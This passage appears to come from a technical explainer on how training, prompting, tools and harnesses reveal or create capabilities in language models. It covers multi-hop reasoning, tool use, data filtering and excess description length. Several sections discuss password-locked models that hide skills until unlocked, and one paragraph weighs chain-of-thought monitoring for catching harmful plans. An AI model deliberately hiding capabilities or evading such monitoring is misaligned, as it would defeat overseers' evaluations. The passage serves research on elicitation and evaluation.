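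In the larger version of the task, with 500 people and 20 relations, 20,000 training questions were enough for almost perfect accuracy on two-hop questions. Three-hop questions required 200,000; with 100,000, accuracy was only about 5 per cent. Four-hop questions required two million. Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, though the claim rests on only three chain lengths in two versions of the task.

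The number of possible questions grows even faster: with 20 relations, each extra hop multiplies it by 20. The 20,000 two-hop training questions were half of all those possible, while the two million four-hop training questions were only an eighth. A network that answers the rest correctly must have learned something more general than a list of answers.

To find out why longer chains required so many training examples, the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps of a four-hop question. The network then learned from 20,000 examples, which suggests that the requirement came mainly from the variety of ways to combine relations rather than the length of the chain. Training networks on two-hop questions first, then three-hop ones, then four-hop ones also cut the number of four-hop examples they needed from two million to 100,000. Mixing the easier questions in with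 the harder ones helped much less.

Inside the network, Yao and colleagues found the same bottom-to-top sequence of lookups. Changing the activity for the first entity in a four-hop chain had most effect in the first layer, while the second entity mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and later ones higher up. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, some sets of relations require a number of layers L that satisfies

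L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where k is the number of hops, p the number of bits used for each number, d the width of the network and H the number of attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text. The proof assumes that where these heads look does not depend on the person in the question. It establishes that the requirement grows in proportion to k, but it sets no useful limit on real models. For the small GPT-2 design they used, with d = 768, H = 12 and 16-bit numbers, the bound would not call for a second layer until a chain had more than about 1.2 million hops. The measurements are much better evidence that depth matters in practice.

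Learning to join facts internally therefore takes far more training data than learning some kinds of joining in writing. Qu's models learned to combine F and G from a few hundred worked examples with each intermediate string written out. Yao and colleagues' networks needed 20,000 questions even for two hops. But those networks were trained from scratch, while Qu's were already general language models, so the figures don't reliably show how much more data internal joining takes.

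### Larger models and real facts

A model can go through extensive ordinary pre-training without gaining this skill. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion or more tokens (pieces of text). In one test, the models read the birth years of three people, then read that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three. They had to give the birth year of one of the second three. Random guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time.

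With nothing else in the prompt, only the 8-billion-parameter models with the standard transformer design did clearly better, scoring about 50 per cent. They would get that score by solving only about a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest. Most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Yet the same models were almost perfect when the short prompt stated the year they had to find.

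This test put all the facts in the prompt, so the models had to join them but not recall them. The models had also only been pre-trained. Allen-Zhu recommends including two-hop examples early in pre-training, because experiments suggest that related skills are hard to add later. The result suggests that the skill may emerge slowly by itself, but it doesn't establish a limit on today's much larger models.

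*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two such models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion), on real facts. Both use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time. One question asked which letter ends the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state. Without written steps, DeepSeek V3 answered 61 per cent of such questions correctly, and Kimi K2 answered 69 per cent.

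These scores are far above those of the small networks, but the tasks differ. The second step here is to spell a name, not to recall another fact about the world, and guessing a common final letter will sometimes give the right answer. The models did much worse when they had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. DeepSeek V3 got 21 per cent of these sums right and Kimi K2 got 27 per cent. Large models can evidently join some facts internally, but how well they do it depends heavily on the task.

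Brauer and colleagues then put meaningless text, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 upwards, between the question and the answer. DeepSeek V3 improved from 61 to 70 per cent on the letter questions, and Kimi K2 from 27 to 36 per cent on the sums. This text adds no information, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute before it answers. The researchers could often read the intermediate values from the network's activity at those positions. When they copied that activity from one question to another, the model sometimes gave the first question's answer.

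When DeepSeek V3 still got a sum wrong, both atomic numbers were present in the network's activity but the total was not, so the model had retrieved the parts and failed to combine them. This fragmentary capability arose naturally, in a model far larger than the ones in which researchers created fragments on purpose.

### What writing the steps changes

Writing out an intermediate answer gives the network extra positions and also feeds the answer back in as input. When a model writes "Hay", the name enters the bottom layer in the same form as in the training examples, so the lower layers can look up Hay's birthplace in the ordinary way. The looped network achieves something similar without producing text. Dots can't, because a dot is the same input whatever the network has just worked out. Brauer and colleagues found that the activity behind the dots resembled a single ordinary pass spread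 over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared in the activity just before the model wrote it.

In the experiment with invented couples, the two test conditions used the same weights and facts, and differed only in whether the instruction asked the model to answer step by step or directly. A request for steps contains no information about Russ or Hay, so it counts as a reasonable prompt under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition. The models therefore had the capability to answer these questions when they could write out the steps. Fine-tuning had shown them written solutions for other chains, so the instruction had them use a method they had already practised.

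The same evidence does not show that models could join the facts internally. Chain of thought replaces the missing internal step with a written one, and models still lack the internal step when they answer without it. Chain of thought is therefore an unlocking step for answering the question, but not for latent two-hop reasoning.

Redwood Research's argument about quick recovery helps explain why a few examples would not transfer the skill from one condition to the other. Permission to write lets the model produce text that it uses to do the task, whereas a password only selects a behaviour. The argument's premises therefore seem not to hold here, even though the model does the whole task well in one condition and the two prompts differ by only a sentence. Training the model to answer directly removes the written text and requires the network to do a lookup that its upper layers may never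 have learned. This would explain why 450 practice questions did not help with new ones.

A claim that a model can or cannot join facts should therefore state whether the model could write before answering, whether the facts were in the prompt or only in its weights, and how it learned them. Llama 3 8B was at chance on pairs of invented facts it had learned from separate documents, but not when one fact was real or when both were in the prompt. An evaluator who tested only the first case could easily mistake a limit of that set-up for a limit of the model.

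Letting a model write out its reasoning doesn't always enable it to combine facts. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* tested models on questions that required facts from two documents, often in different languages. In some settings, up to 18 per cent of Gemma 3's wrong answers were to questions whose two parts it could answer separately. Asking it to think step by step fixed only some of these failures. Prompts that supplied the smaller questions in order helped much more, raising the average overlap with the correct answers from about 7 to 40 per cent. But these prompts also divided the problem for the model, which was part of what it had failed to do.

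Some AI safety researchers hope to detect harmful plans by monitoring a model's chain of thought, which would work best if models had to write down any complicated reasoning. Balesni and colleagues began by asking whether models do have to, but they caution against answering that question with puzzles about spouses and birthplaces, because an AI agent planning something harmful may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, where they are easier to join. They suggest having agents attempt realistic tasks while another model monitors their written reasoning, to see whether the monitor catches misbehaviour.

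## Capabilities that depend on a missing tool

A model that writes out its steps can store intermediate results in the text, but it still has to work out those results itself. A calculator, a Python interpreter or a search engine can supply results that the model could not have produced, at least not in a practical length of text. Without such a tool, a model may have every other part of a skill and still fail. The fix depends on what the tool would have contributed.

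### Access, interface or outside skill

In the simplest case, the model has learned to use a tool but lacks access to it. For example, most chat models learned Python from their training text. If such a model is asked to total a spreadsheet column with 50,000 rows, it may write a correct program but have no way to run it. An evaluator can check this by running the program separately. If the output is right, the model lacked only a machine to run its code. A better prompt wouldn't fix this, but access to a machine would fix it immediately, without further training.

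Sometimes a model has access to a tool but doesn't know how to use its interface. Suppose a library catalogue accepts searches only in its own code, with "AU=" before an author's name and "YR>" before a year. A model that has never seen the code will send requests that the catalogue rejects, even if it understands what the reader wants. A page of instructions in the prompt may be enough to fix this. If the interface is complicated, or the model has to judge when a search is worthwhile, the model may need training.

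The tool may also supply the ability that the model lacks. A model that has learned no French can pass a French letter to a translation program and copy out the English. As with the dictionary in the prompt, success shows only that the model can use the aid. The model and the program can translate the letter together, but the model still can't translate it alone.

| What the model lacks | Example | Would a prompt fix it? | Would access fix it? | Would training fix it? |
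|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Adding up 50,000 rows with a program it can write | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Knowledge of the interface | Searching a catalogue that has its own code | Often, if it explains the code | Not alone | Yes |
| The skill itself | Translating from a language it never learned | Only by supplying the translation or a dictionary | Yes, for model and tool together | Yes, by teaching the language |

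Swapping the model or the tool can help show which one supplies a capability. If a much weaker model gets equally good translations from the same program, the skill is in the program. If two models use the same interpreter and one solves far more mathematics problems, the difference comes from the calculations each model gives it. In many real uses, both contribute, because the interpreter does the arithmetic but the model determines what to calculate.

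Learning a tool's interface can take little computing power compared with the original training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that fine-tuning one model to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools took about 0.1 per cent as much computing power as its pre-training. For a model that learned to use a web browser, the figure was about 0.01 per cent.

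Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both teach a model to use tools. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compared them on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning did consistently better on data like that used in training, while reinforcement learning did modestly better on other datasets. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning on the Countdown number game raised the average number of working tool calls from below one per attempt to about one, and accuracy also rose. But problems where every sampled attempt failed provided little training signal, as also happens in reinforcement learning without tools.

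### Why more samples can't replace a tool

A model might be asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 have a square whose digits add up to a prime number. The square of 417 is 173,889, and its digits add up to 36, which is not prime, so 417 doesn't count. There is no obvious formula, so the model has to check every number, which takes a million steps.

If each written check takes 20 tokens, the full answer takes 20 million. With a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, which is typical of experiments with small models, the model would get through about 800 numbers. A program for the whole job takes only a few lines:

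```
total = 0
for n in range(1, 1000001):
    s = sum(int(d) for d in str(n * n))
    if s > 1 and all(s % d for d in range(2, s)):
        total += 1
print(total)
```

Sampling 256 written answers instead of one would hardly help, because each starts again from 1 and runs out of space at about the same point. The model could guess the total, but it would have little chance of being right.

A scaffold could get around the length limit by passing the running total from one answer to the next, about 1,200 times. But the model, unlike the interpreter, would make slips, and these would accumulate. If it slipped once in every 100,000 checks, only about one run in 22,000 would finish without a slip.

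However, a long calculation needs a tool only if there is no shorter way to the answer. The earlier example of alternating F and G ten thousand times has a shortcut. Five rounds of F followed by G add 3 to every digit and return the digits to their original order, so 48213 becomes 71546. Ten such sets add 30 to each digit, which leaves it unchanged because only the last digit of each sum is kept. The string is back at 48213 after every 100 operations, including after ten thousand or a million. A model that noticed this could answer without running any code. If access to an interpreter fixes a failure, the model may have lacked either the means to do the calculation or the insight that made it unnecessary.

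### A proof that tools extend a model's reach

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, formalize the argument that tools enlarge the set of solutions a model can reach. They count a solution as reachable if the model produces it with probability at least ε. This threshold must be above zero because a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability.

Suppose a correct solution y includes the output of a function that nobody can predict without running it, and that this output is m bits long. A model with the tool can simply ask for the output. Without the tool, the same model has to guess it. If p(y) is the probability of producing the solution with the tool and q(y) the probability without it, then

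q(y) = p(y) × 2^(−m).

With 20 bits, the guess succeeds about once in a million tries. With 256 bits, the output length of a common cryptographic function, no feasible number of samples would be enough. For a large enough m, the solution is above the threshold only with the tool.

The proof assumes that both systems contain the same language model, that the tool always gives the same output for the same input, and that the function's outputs are as unpredictable as random numbers. Most mathematics problems don't fit the last assumption, because a model can often reason its way to the answer. The theorem therefore shows that tools make a difference on some problems, but not how many such problems a given test contains.

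Lin and Xu also claim that adding a tool loses nothing, because the model can always answer without it. Their argument shows only that the old solutions keep a nonzero probability, which could still fall below ε. A model that has learned to rely on Python might produce some of its former written solutions too rarely for anyone to find them.

A second theorem concerns length. Lin and Xu call a strategy feasible if the model can carry it out within a budget of B tokens, including everything it sends to the tool and receives back. Writing out the steps of many algorithms takes more tokens as the problem grows, while the program stays about the same length. Once the problem is large enough, only the program fits the budget, as with the million squares. The budget doesn't include the interpreter's running time, so a program that would take a thousand years to run counts as feasible. The theorem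 compares ways of carrying out the same algorithm, so it doesn't rule out a different, much shorter route to the answer, like the one for F and G.

Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to other tools. A search engine returns facts that a model would otherwise have to guess, and an external memory can hold more than the model can read at once.

### How much tools add in practice

Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such gains. They defined a tool's "compute-equivalent gain" as how many times as much training compute a model would need to perform equally well without the tool. The estimated gain was above 5 for most of the tools, prompts and scaffolds they examined, and above 20 for some. But they had little confidence in the individual figures, which they derived entirely from other researchers' results with models that are now old. The measure also doesn't distinguish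 between solving new problems and solving the same ones more often.

To measure this more directly, Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems with Python. They then compared it with the original model working only in text, using Omni-MATH-512, a selection of 512 very hard competition problems.

| Test | pass@1, text → Python | pass@256, text → Python |
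|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% → 78.3% | 90.0% → 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% → 68.4% | 86.7% → 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% → 51.3% | 68.4% → 82.0% |

Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the differences at 256 answers are two problems in one year and three in the other. On the harder set, which is more informative, 15.4 per cent of the problems were solvable only with Python and 1.8 per cent only without it.

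These results don't isolate the effect of the tool, because the model with Python had also been trained with reinforcement learning and the text-only model in this comparison had not. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in text tends to lower scores at large k, so training alone probably doesn't explain the increase. A cleaner test would include the original model with Python but no further training, and a text-only model with the same amount of training as the Python model.

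Python also helped on problems where calculation seemed unlikely to matter. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how far standard algorithms could solve each problem. Even on the problems with the lowest ratings, the model with Python led by about 9 points at 256 answers. Lin and Xu found examples in which the model used short programs to test a guess before attempting a proof. In a problem about polygons inside a circle, it derived an equation and then wrote a program to test all 10,000 possible pairs of side counts, a search too long to write down.

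Using a tool more often does not guarantee better results. When Lin and Xu changed training to reward earlier use of Python, the average number of rounds of code per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of more attempts and more tool use. Its measure, PASS@(k,T), is pass@k with each attempt limited to T rounds of tool use. In one example, a model is asked the nationality of a film's director. It has to find the director's name before it can search for that person, so it needs two rounds. Extra attempts with one round won't help unless the model remembers or guesses the missing fact.

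The model in the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search a small set of paragraphs. On questions that compare two things, its success rate was near zero without searching. With up to five rounds of searching, it solved 82 of 100 questions at least once in 64 attempts. The near-zero rate probably understates what the model knew, because many such questions have only two possible answers, and 64 guesses should often have included the right one. Instructions to use the search tool may have kept the model from answering when it had no searches available.

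After reinforcement learning on 200 questions, the model solved 86 comparison questions. It also solved 81 questions that need dependent searches, like the one about the director, up from 77. After supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same 200 questions, it solved 85 comparison questions and 73 dependent-search questions. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do on dependent-search questions. But the net gain of four came from five newly solved questions and one lost. If training had made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time.

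The advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning is more convincing. Nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after supervised fine-tuning, a split that would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The experiment used one small model, and reinforcement learning did not teach it to make longer chains of searches. Its scores levelled off at two rounds of searching both before and after training.

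### When the missing part is information

A model may reason and read well but lack the facts that a question requires. Researchers can create this gap by removing text about a subject from the pre-training data. Unlike a password lock, this filtering leaves no hidden knowledge to recover, unless it missed some of the text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text on some hazardous biology topics. The models lost little or no ability on unrelated subjects. They still substantially resisted relearning the missing material after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards in the comparison could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid methods that only suppress what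 a model has learned.

By contrast, a single demonstration was often enough to unlock the password-locked models. The comparison isn't exact, because learning a body of facts is a different task from learning to give better answers, but it still fits the view that eliciting knowledge a model already has takes much less training than teaching it new knowledge.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered and unfiltered models multiple-choice questions with a passage that contained the answer, and both did well. The researchers had designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert who had the passage, so the test measured reading more than expertise. A search engine could supply such passages automatically. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine directly, so a model that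 only relays the results may not add much.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless test subject and removed individual medical words and phrases, instead of whole documents, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but filtering barely changed its results in non-biological subjects.

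Fine-tuning on medical text could restore the lost performance, but the largest filtered model needed about 13 times as many tokens as a model that had learned medicine and then had that knowledge suppressed. The suppressed model got much better at predicting medical text almost immediately, whereas the filtered models improved gradually. We would expect this if fine-tuning uncovered knowledge the suppressed model already had but had to teach it to the filtered models.

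A few words from the missing subject do not supply the missing information. When a question contained medical terms, the filtered models often repeated them but almost always misused them. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A passage can provide the fact needed to answer a particular question, but a model that has to connect many facts on its own would need either a good search tool and the skill to use it, or much more training.

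### The same model with two ways of remembering

The missing tool can also be memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which a player must discover what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. Scores depend on how many actions the player takes compared with human players, so a score of 60 per cent does not mean a model solved 60 per cent of the games. Software called a harness connects the model to each game and determines what the model can see of its earlier work.

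ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part. Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, but it achieved them at different settings for how much reasoning to do. The same setting in both harnesses gives a fairer comparison:

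| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had described the problem in July, when it was testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with no change to the model. OpenAI benefits from reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found an even larger difference.

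The adapter preserves work Astra has already done, much like a scaffold that copies 82134 from one prompt into the next. As far as these descriptions show, it gives the model no rules, solutions or extra training. Astra's weights could therefore support a higher score than 62.7 per cent. A developer who saw only that score would have underestimated what the model could do with the software its maker designed for it.

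Like every score on these games, 99.9 and 62.7 per cent depend partly on the arrangement for passing information from one move to the next. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions and argues that a future general intelligence should succeed with it. On this view, choosing what to write down is part of the test, and Astra could solve the games but was less reliable at keeping the notes the Standard harness required. Better instructions about notes, or training in keeping them, might close some of the gap without new software.

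It is also unclear from the results which feature of the adapter mattered most. Retained reasoning may not explain most of the improvement, because Astra scored 96.7 per cent with its reasoning setting at "none". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this score is 34 points above Astra's best with the Standard harness. If the "none" setting really turns off hidden reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to retain, and most of the improvement must have come from how it handled the history.

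The same article warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, a comparison that spread widely after Astra's release. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not, so the difference reflects both a better model and a better memory. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra still scores much higher, with 62.7 per cent against Sol's 7.8. ARC Prize now labels its results by harness because the two conditions measure different things.

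ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. But Astra wrote these tools itself, unlike the translation program. PRO-LONG supplied somewhere to run them, and much of the skill in them must therefore have come from Astra.

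## Measuring whether training revealed a skill or taught it

Training changes a model's weights, unlike connecting it to a tool, so a higher score afterwards doesn't show whether the model learned a new skill or only started using one it already had. The number of training examples is a rough guide at best, because Greenblatt and colleagues needed only one example to recover some complete skills but hundreds to recover another.

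Donoway and colleagues instead propose excess description length (EDL), which estimates how many bits of information a model gained from its training data that also help it with new examples.

### Turning loss into bits

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. If the correct answer has probability p, the model's loss on that example is

loss = −log₂ p.

A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits, and 0.93 gives about 0.1 bits. The loss is also roughly the number of bits needed to send the correct answer to someone with a copy of the same model, because the two people can use short codes for answers to which the model assigns high probability and longer codes for the rest.

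Donoway and colleagues imagine that Alice has trained a model and wants Bob to have an identical one. Bob has the starting model, the questions and the exact training recipe, but not the answers. Alice encodes the first answer with the starting model and sends it. Both train their copies on it, and Alice encodes the second answer with the updated model. When she has sent every answer, Bob can finish the training. The total length of her messages is the sum of the model's losses on each example, measured just before it trains on that example.

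Some of that length never goes away, because even the final model can't predict new answers perfectly. EDL subtracts this part:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before the model trains on it, and L is the final model's average loss on new test examples.

Suppose two models each train on ten examples and finish with a test loss of 0.1 bits. The first has a loss of 3 bits on the opening example and 0.1 on the other nine:

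EDL = 3 + 9 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.1 = 2.9 bits.

The second has a loss of 3 bits on eight examples before it improves:

EDL = 8 × 3 + 2 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.1 = 23.2 bits.

A test after training would find the two models equally good, but the second took eight times as much information to get there.

They also differ in how EDL grows with the amount of data. The first model's total EDL reaches 2.9 bits after one example and stays there, so its EDL per example falls to 1.45 bits with two examples and 0.29 with ten. If the second model had trained on only four examples, its test loss would still have been about 3 bits, and its EDL would have been 4 × 3 − 4 × 3 = 0. After ten examples, its EDL is 2.32 bits per example.

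EDL doesn't count memorised answers. If the trainer assigns answers at random, a model may memorise them all, but its loss on new examples won't fall and EDL will be about zero. Repeated passes through the same data don't lengthen Alice's messages, though they can raise EDL by lowering the final test loss. The hundreds of passes that Greenblatt and colleagues made over a single demonstration therefore supplied no more information than the demonstration contained.

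A rough count of bits also helps explain why multiple choice took so many more examples to unlock than long answers did. The speaker in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk on the same experiments, estimates that each multiple-choice answer provides about one token of information. A model that assigns equal probability to four options has a loss of 2 bits per answer, so 300 answers would supply at most 600 bits. A single worked solution of 400 tokens, with an average loss of 1.5 bits per token, would supply as much. These figures are illustrative because the researchers counted examples rather than bits.

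### Choosing a skill or collecting its parts

Donoway and colleagues use simplified models of learning to explain why EDL might separate elicitation from teaching. One of them, hypothesis collapse, describes a learner that already has several complete procedures for responding but is uncertain which one its trainer wants. Suppose there are eight, all equally likely, and the trainer shows an example whose answer only one of them would produce. The learner had given that answer a probability of 1/8, so its loss is 3 bits. After that it uses the right procedure, and its losses are low, much like those of the first model above. The initial loss is 3 bits however complicated the procedure is, because the example only selects among procedures the learner already has.

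Donoway and colleagues add that even a yes-or-no answer can supply many bits in this way, though this holds only when the answer is surprising. If one of the eight procedures gives "yes" and the other seven give "no", a "yes" supplies 3 bits, a "no" supplies only about 0.2, and the average is about half a bit. A trainer who gives short answers will therefore probably need several examples, even for a skill that is ready to use.

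The other important model is the coupon collector, named after a puzzle about how many random purchases it takes to complete a set of coupons. Here a task has K components, and each training example contains one of them at random. The expected number of examples needed to meet them all is

K × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K),

which grows roughly as K log K. For ten components it is about 29, and for a hundred about 519. The last components take the longest to find. Once the learner has met nine out of ten, it needs ten more examples on average to meet the last.

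If the task is impossible without every component, test loss stays high until the last one arrives, and EDL stays near zero until then. The calculation in the paper uses a more forgiving version, in which each component helps with its own share of the questions as soon as the learner has met it. If each one lowers the loss on its questions by Δ bits, then after n examples

EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

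With ten components worth 3 bits each, this gives:

| Training examples | Total EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 18 | 16.1 bits | 0.90 bits |
| 100 | 30.0 bits | 0.30 bits |

EDL per example rises while the learner is still meeting new components and falls once most examples repeat components it has already met. It peaks at about 1.8 × K examples, when the learner has met roughly 83 per cent of the components, so the peak does not mean that the learner has met them all.

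Neither of these accounts quite fits Qu's M2 models, which could do F and G separately but not together. They had both operations, but no ready-made procedure for an example to select. In a figure caption, Donoway and colleagues classify a model that knows the necessary components and gets better at using them as a case of elicitation. On that reading, worked examples of F-then-G would elicit a skill that the model had never performed. But if joining operations is itself a component, it is the missing coupon, and the same examples teach it.

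### Predicted signs and the evidence so far

Donoway and colleagues predict three differences between elicitation and teaching. One concerns adapters, small sets of parameters that developers train while leaving the rest of the model fixed. An adapter can store only a limited amount of information, and beyond some number of bits per trained parameter, training one works less well than fine-tuning the whole model.

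| What to measure | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per example as the dataset grows | Falls from the start | May rise before it falls |
| Total EDL compared with the improvement | Small | Large |
| Bits per parameter at which an adapter falls behind | About 0.01 to 0.1 | Above 1 |

For an adapter with 10,000 parameters, the last row corresponds to between 100 and 1,000 bits for elicitation and more than 10,000 for teaching.

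The numbers come from a short preview of experiments that Donoway and colleagues report in a companion paper. The experiments tested Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In the most relevant one, the researchers taught a model a component, such as multiplication in operator notation, before measuring EDL on a task that required it. This cut the information the model needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. EDL correctly fell almost to zero when the answers were randomly shuffled.

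The companion is probably *Bits That Count*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML that applies the same measure to the same question. *Bits That Count* reports in its abstract that a few bits in a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance, and that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching. It adds reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following to the tasks. The abstract doesn't state the thresholds, and the preview gives them without error margins or details of individual runs, so they are better treated as early estimates.

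It is also unclear why the two adapter thresholds differ. Allen-Zhu estimated in 2024 that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of such estimates at 2 to 4. A teaching threshold above 1 bit per parameter is of the same order, so an adapter that has to hold a new skill may run out of capacity. An adapter that falls behind at 0.1 bits per parameter should still have ample capacity. But the storage estimates are for facts in whole models, and Donoway and colleagues leave the cause of the thresholds open.

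Qu measured accuracy rather than EDL, but the results for M2 allow a rough comparison. For Qwen3, the first 100 mixed examples added 6 points to pass@1, and the next 200 added about 34 points per hundred. Qwen2.5 gained 5 points from the first 100 and then 7 per hundred. Gemma gained 55 points and then 21 per hundred. The returns rose for the two Qwen models, as they might when training teaches a skill, and fell for Gemma, the only model that had solved any training problems beforehand. This is only suggestive, because a problem counts as solved only if every step is right, so accuracy can jump even while the loss falls steadily.

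Another weakness of EDL as a test is that it depends on the training recipe as well as the model. The two invented cases above could both describe a single model with a complete skill, trained once with a sensible step size and once with a step size so small that the model didn't change noticeably until eight examples had passed. Donoway and colleagues recommend keeping the recipe fixed in any comparison. They also recommend scoring only the answer itself, since a model may use its first few examples to learn how to format a reply.

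An average over test questions can hide a rare but important skill. If training saves 3 bits on 1 per cent of questions and nothing on the rest, the average saving is only 0.03 bits per question. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet apply to reinforcement learning, which much of the argument about new skills concerns.

### How few parameters are enough

Another approach is to limit how much of the model can change. If training only a few parameters produces a large improvement, those parameters can't contain most of the skill. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95 per cent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. In a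 model with 8 billion parameters, 100 parameters are one in 80 million, and at 16 bits each they hold at most 1,600 bits.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model then correctly answered 91 per cent of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, which is too small to hold a collection of mathematical facts, so the model must already have had nearly all the mathematics it needed.

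Supervised fine-tuning needed changes 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same performance. The number of parameters needed therefore depends on the training method as well as on what the model already knew. One possible reason for the difference is that a demonstration also trains the model to copy its wording, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right. A small update may still take many attempts to find, because the 208 bits limit only what the update can contain.

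Ward, Riechers and Shai used a rank-1 adapter, which changes the rows in each table of weights by multiples of a single pattern. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, such a change takes 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. On reasoning tests, their adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the performance achieved by a much larger update.

Researchers can improve a model without changing its weights. Balasubramanian and colleagues recorded how a small model's internal activity differed from that of its further-trained version, mapped the difference onto a larger model's internal activity, and added it while the larger model ran. Transferring the difference associated with mathematical reasoning from Qwen3-4B-Base to Qwen3-14B-Base raised the larger model's score on a mathematics test from 61.1 to 71.3 per cent. The developer's own further-trained 14B model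 scored 67.8 per cent. The transfer used no correct answers, but the difference came from the small model's further training, so it may have carried over something the small model learned there.

Interpreting these results requires a comparison with models that have no relevant knowledge. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) provides a small comparison of this kind. Training could adjust only a limited number of values, each of which changed many weights at once. A tiny pre-trained language model learned to classify film reviews with roughly 1,800 to 2,600 of these values, equal to about half of 1 per cent of its trainable weights. Small networks trained from scratch needed 14 to 32 per cent. Those networks also had different designs and tasks, so pre-training may not explain the whole difference.

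A small update can't teach a model a large body of facts, but it could teach a short rule. A model that already does F and G might be able to store the rule "apply the next operation to the last result" in a few hundred bits. The number of trained parameters can therefore help distinguish a model that already knew medicine from one that didn't, but it is much less useful for distinguishing a locked skill from a fragmentary one that lacks a single simple piece.

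### Four tests on four models

The measures suggest four questions that an evaluator could ask about an improved model. For each one, a "yes" counts as evidence that training revealed the skill:

1. Could a fair prompt have produced the skill before training? This follows the definition by Greenblatt and colleagues.
2. Could repeated sampling have produced it? This is close to the criterion that Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call accessible support, meaning the behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget.
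3. Did the model need only a few bits of training? EDL is meant to answer this.
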